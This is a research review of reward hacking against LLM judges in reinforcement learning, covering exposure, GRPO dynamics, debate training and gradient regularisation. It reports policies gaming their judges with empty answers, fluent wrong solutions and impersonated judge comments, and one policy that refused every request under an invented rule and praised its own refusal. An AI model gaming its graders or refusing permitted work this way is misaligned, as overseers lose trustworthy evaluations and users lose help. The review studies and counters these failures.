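Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an early case by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a policy on reasoning problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these phrases, even though it only had to compare each response with the correct answer in its prompt.

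Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers, some of them single punctuation marks, on other judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B marked the most successful empty answer correct 71% of the time, GPT-4o did so 29% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 did so 3% to 4% of the time.

Some newer models have the same flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that Qwen3.6-35B accepted one particular empty answer on 85% of 471 mathematics problems, though the related Qwen3.8-27B accepted no single empty answer on more than 1.5% of them. Their main question was which of a judge's many flaws a policy will exploit.

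### Exposure

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge then rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates and call the product exposure:

exposure = share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern

The expected number of undeserved rewards per training step is the number of answers in the step, multiplied by the fraction that are a given type of empty answer and by the rate at which the judge accepts that type. Each step in these runs had 256 answers. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers were unsupported assurances that the answer was right, and the judge accepted 61% of such assurances, so the expected number was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 per step. Another 0.59% were empty appeals to a theorem, and the judge accepted 90% of those, which adds 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4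 per step.

The policy exploited the unsupported assurances first, starting at step 60, even though the appeals to a theorem had a higher false-positive rate. A formula fitted to earlier runs had predicted that exploitation would start at step 82, with a range of 44 to 153.

The main experiment used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 known patterns. Without intervention, the policy almost never produced any of these patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), and in three control runs it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy. They made three starting policies, so that a pattern rare in one was common in another, and trained them with GRPO against seven judges.

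The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. These 12 runs started from three policies, so they aren't fully independent. Six later runs each started from a different policy, with only two patterns planted in 3% to 4% of the examples. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six, while in each run either the false-positive rate or the frequency would have predicted the other pattern.

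A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would learn to exploit it. A judge trained specially to check answers was right on 98% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93% for the model it was built from. Yet on hard problems, all three starting policies learned to exploit the specialised judge, and only one learned to exploit the original model. Almost none of the ordinary answers are empty, so a judge can score very well on them and still accept most empty answers.

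### Why hard problems are riskier

The policy exploited undeserved rewards only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times, even patterns expected to earn 9.4 undeserved rewards per step did not spread.

GRPO compares answers within a group, which explains much of this. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives an answer an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time therefore does much better than the average answer to a hard problem, but no better than the average answer to an easy one. However, the hard and easy problems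 came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

The same comparison within groups explains why a policy may later switch to another loophole. Once one pattern fills most of the group, another can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. In all six runs where a second pattern later spread, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

Blocking a known loophole may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a program to reject the first pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

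### Do better judges hold out longer?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level mathematics. Eight judges supplied the rewards, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges didn't see the correct answers. Wang measured how deeply a policy fooled its judge with this formula:

(later false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate)

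For example, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers at the start of training and 54% late in training. This gives (0.54 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.41, so the policy had learned to get wrong answers accepted in about two-fifths of the cases where the judge had originally rejected them.

Policies fooled judges less deeply when the judges were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Against the smaller policy, the depth measure was 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 for Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But size did not guarantee resistance, as the measure ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three developers.

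Wang's results are evidence against the theory that a policy takes longer to fool a judge the further the judge's ability exceeds its own. In one planned comparison, the policy facing the judge with the larger lead fooled it 3.5 times sooner. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to rule the theory out, and only one judge was smaller than the policy it judged.

The policies in this study wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong final sum, rather than empty answers. No simple filter would catch these mistakes. The judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any combination. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judges' approval raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points. It raised the smaller policy's by only two, which could be chance, so the judges may not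 have caused that policy's lack of progress.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that train on their own verdicts. In one case the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The study also shows that a strict judge is not necessarily robust. The strictest of three judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers at first and 93% after one round of training, the highest rate of the three.

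### Judges that reason, and what a held-out judge can prove

Wang's judges answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. They treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the trusted judge and had it score answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some directly and some after reasoning. The smaller judges' scores served as rewards for training policies, and the trusted judge scored the policies' answers.

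Policies trained on non-reasoning judges soon earned almost full marks from the in-loop judge, while the trusted judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. With most of the reasoning judges, both scores rose, so anyone relying on the trusted judge as a held-out check would have considered these runs successful.

The policies had learned to fool both judges. In all 100 answers that Liu and colleagues read from one policy, it refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. The trusted judge's prompt already warned against answers designed to win high scores, and more specific warnings didn't help.

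The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. On creative-writing requests from Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the policy, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5. The strategy worked even though the requests were different and the judge now compared answers in pairs. A second policy, trained on a judge that compared answers in pairs, also misled GPT-4.1 and scored even higher on the benchmark. Policies that started from two other models scored lower. GPT-4.1 and the trusted judge both come from OpenAI, and a judge from another company might have been harder to fool.

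The judges' agreement with the trusted judge on ordinary answers did not predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 0.88 on agreement, slightly better than the 0.86 of a 4-billion-parameter judge that did. Yet the trusted judge gave low scores to the policies trained with the non-reasoning judge and high scores to those trained with the reasoning judge.

The reasoning judges were trained on the trusted judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues left out that training, the policies again raised only the in-loop judge's score. This suggests that a held-out judge is a poor check if the in-loop judge learned from it.

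Some tricks transfer less well between judges. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. It accepted few of the answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, but more of those that had fooled the two larger ones.

Even when a held-out judge's scores rise along with the in-loop scores, someone still needs to read the answers. Using a panel of judges makes the held-out check harder to pass. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agree that it is. Each model matched human graders about as well as human graders usually match each other, but the paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

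### Retrained judges and panels as remedies

Retraining a judge can fix a known weakness. Zhao and colleagues labelled 20,000 opening sentences that contained no solution as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The smaller of the two judges they trained this way accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, even though none had appeared in its training data. It also agreed closely with human verdicts (kappa 0.90). This remedy depends on knowing what kind of answer to label as wrong, and it would probably do little against fluent solutions with a mistake in the last line.

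Two simpler remedies, asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict and taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably reduce the false positives and sometimes increased them.

Even a panel of different judges may share the error that damages the trained model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 such answers in training. On new questions, the model trained with this judge declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, though it could still name almost all of them when prevented from declining. Training with a majority vote of five judges did nearly as much damage, with losses of 85% and 95% for the two models tested.

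*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to use disagreement between judges as part of the reward. That may help when judges make different mistakes, but there is no disagreement to use when they all make the same one.

### Debate training

Another approach gives the judge an opponent's view of each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. Each round has three steps:

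1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a critique that tries to convince the judge that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

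Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. This two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which probably matters more because without an answer key nobody knows when to stop training.

The critic can game the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 50 to 150 words. The limit kept training stable but may have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply offset much of the weaker judge's disadvantage, although the replies relied on emphatic formatting and accusations.

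The solver learned to game the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side instead of one, and critics that didn't train alongside the solver brought no improvement. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

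### Limits on how the policy changes

Researchers can restrict how the policy learns instead of improving the judge, usually by penalising the policy for drifting away from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative based on the idea that many loopholes work only under narrow conditions. For example, a judge may reward a wrong answer only when it has a particular odd format. A small change to the policy's weights would then lose the reward, whereas a real improvement should survive such changes.

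The gradient measures how sharply the reward changes as the weights change. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients, so training maximises

reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the policy towards regions where the reward is nearly flat, but doesn't require it to stay close to the starting model.

Ackermann and colleagues tested both penalties on school-level mathematics, using a small judge that was given the correct answers. The table shows the policies' accuracy on new problems.

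| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks answers, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularisation prevented this and worked better than the drift penalty for both policies, but neither method worked as well as using a program to check the answers. The larger policy's exact results are less certain because, unlike the smaller policy's, they are not averaged over three runs.

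The drift penalty doesn't always stop a policy from gaming its judge. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy gamed it every time. The judge had no correct answer to compare responses with, which may have made it easier to game.

If a judge rewards a whole region of bad answers equally, that region is flat, so gradient regularisation may steer the policy towards it. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't see it happen.

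### What probably carries over to novelty

The idea of exposure does not depend on the judge assessing correctness. A policy trained for novelty should also be most likely to exploit tricks that it already produces and the judge already rewards. Such tricks may be far more common at the start of training than empty answers are in mathematics, because models often use impressive jargon or exotic settings without being trained to.

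Researchers could estimate the danger before training by sampling ideas from the starting policy and recording how often each suspicious feature appears. They would then add the feature to ideas that experts consider unoriginal and measure how often the judge calls the results novel. If 5% of the policy's ideas had an exotic setting, and the judge wrongly rated 20% of unoriginal ideas with such a setting as novel, a step with 256 ideas would produce about 2.6 undeserved rewards. Exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs began at about 1.9 per step, but that number would differ for another policy and task. Requiring a minimum quality might not help, since an old idea in an exotic setting can be well written.

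The counterpart of a hard problem is a prompt on which the policy seldom has a new idea. If the judge wrongly scores a stale idea as new on such a prompt, that idea will score well above the rest of its group and get a large advantage. Researchers could test whether their checks catch this by deliberately giving the judge a bias, for example towards exotic settings. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed of this kind for judges that score answers against a list of criteria.

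The remedies are less certain to carry over. Debate could suit judging novelty in one respect, because a critic can name an earlier paper that contains the same idea. But the judge would need to look the paper up, since a critic rewarded for winning may invent one. For fiction, a critic can nearly always point to a similar story, and the judge would still have to decide how much the resemblance matters. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjective tasks than in mathematics.

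Gradient regularisation should help most against loopholes that depend on exact wording. A judge that generally favours exotic settings would reward many versions of the same trick, so the reward around that loophole might be too flat for the penalty to prevent it.

A judge's general preferences may also carry over to new questions more than its knowledge of the right answers does. In Yue and Vance's experiments, rewarding a wrong answer mostly affected that question, and knowledge of the right answers improved only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. But a judge's doubts about a whole category carried over to new questions, as did a preference for long answers. A novelty judge that undervalues ideas from one field could similarly teach a policy to stop proposing them. The average novelty score might not reveal the loss, so researchers would have to compare how often each kind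 of idea appears before and after training.
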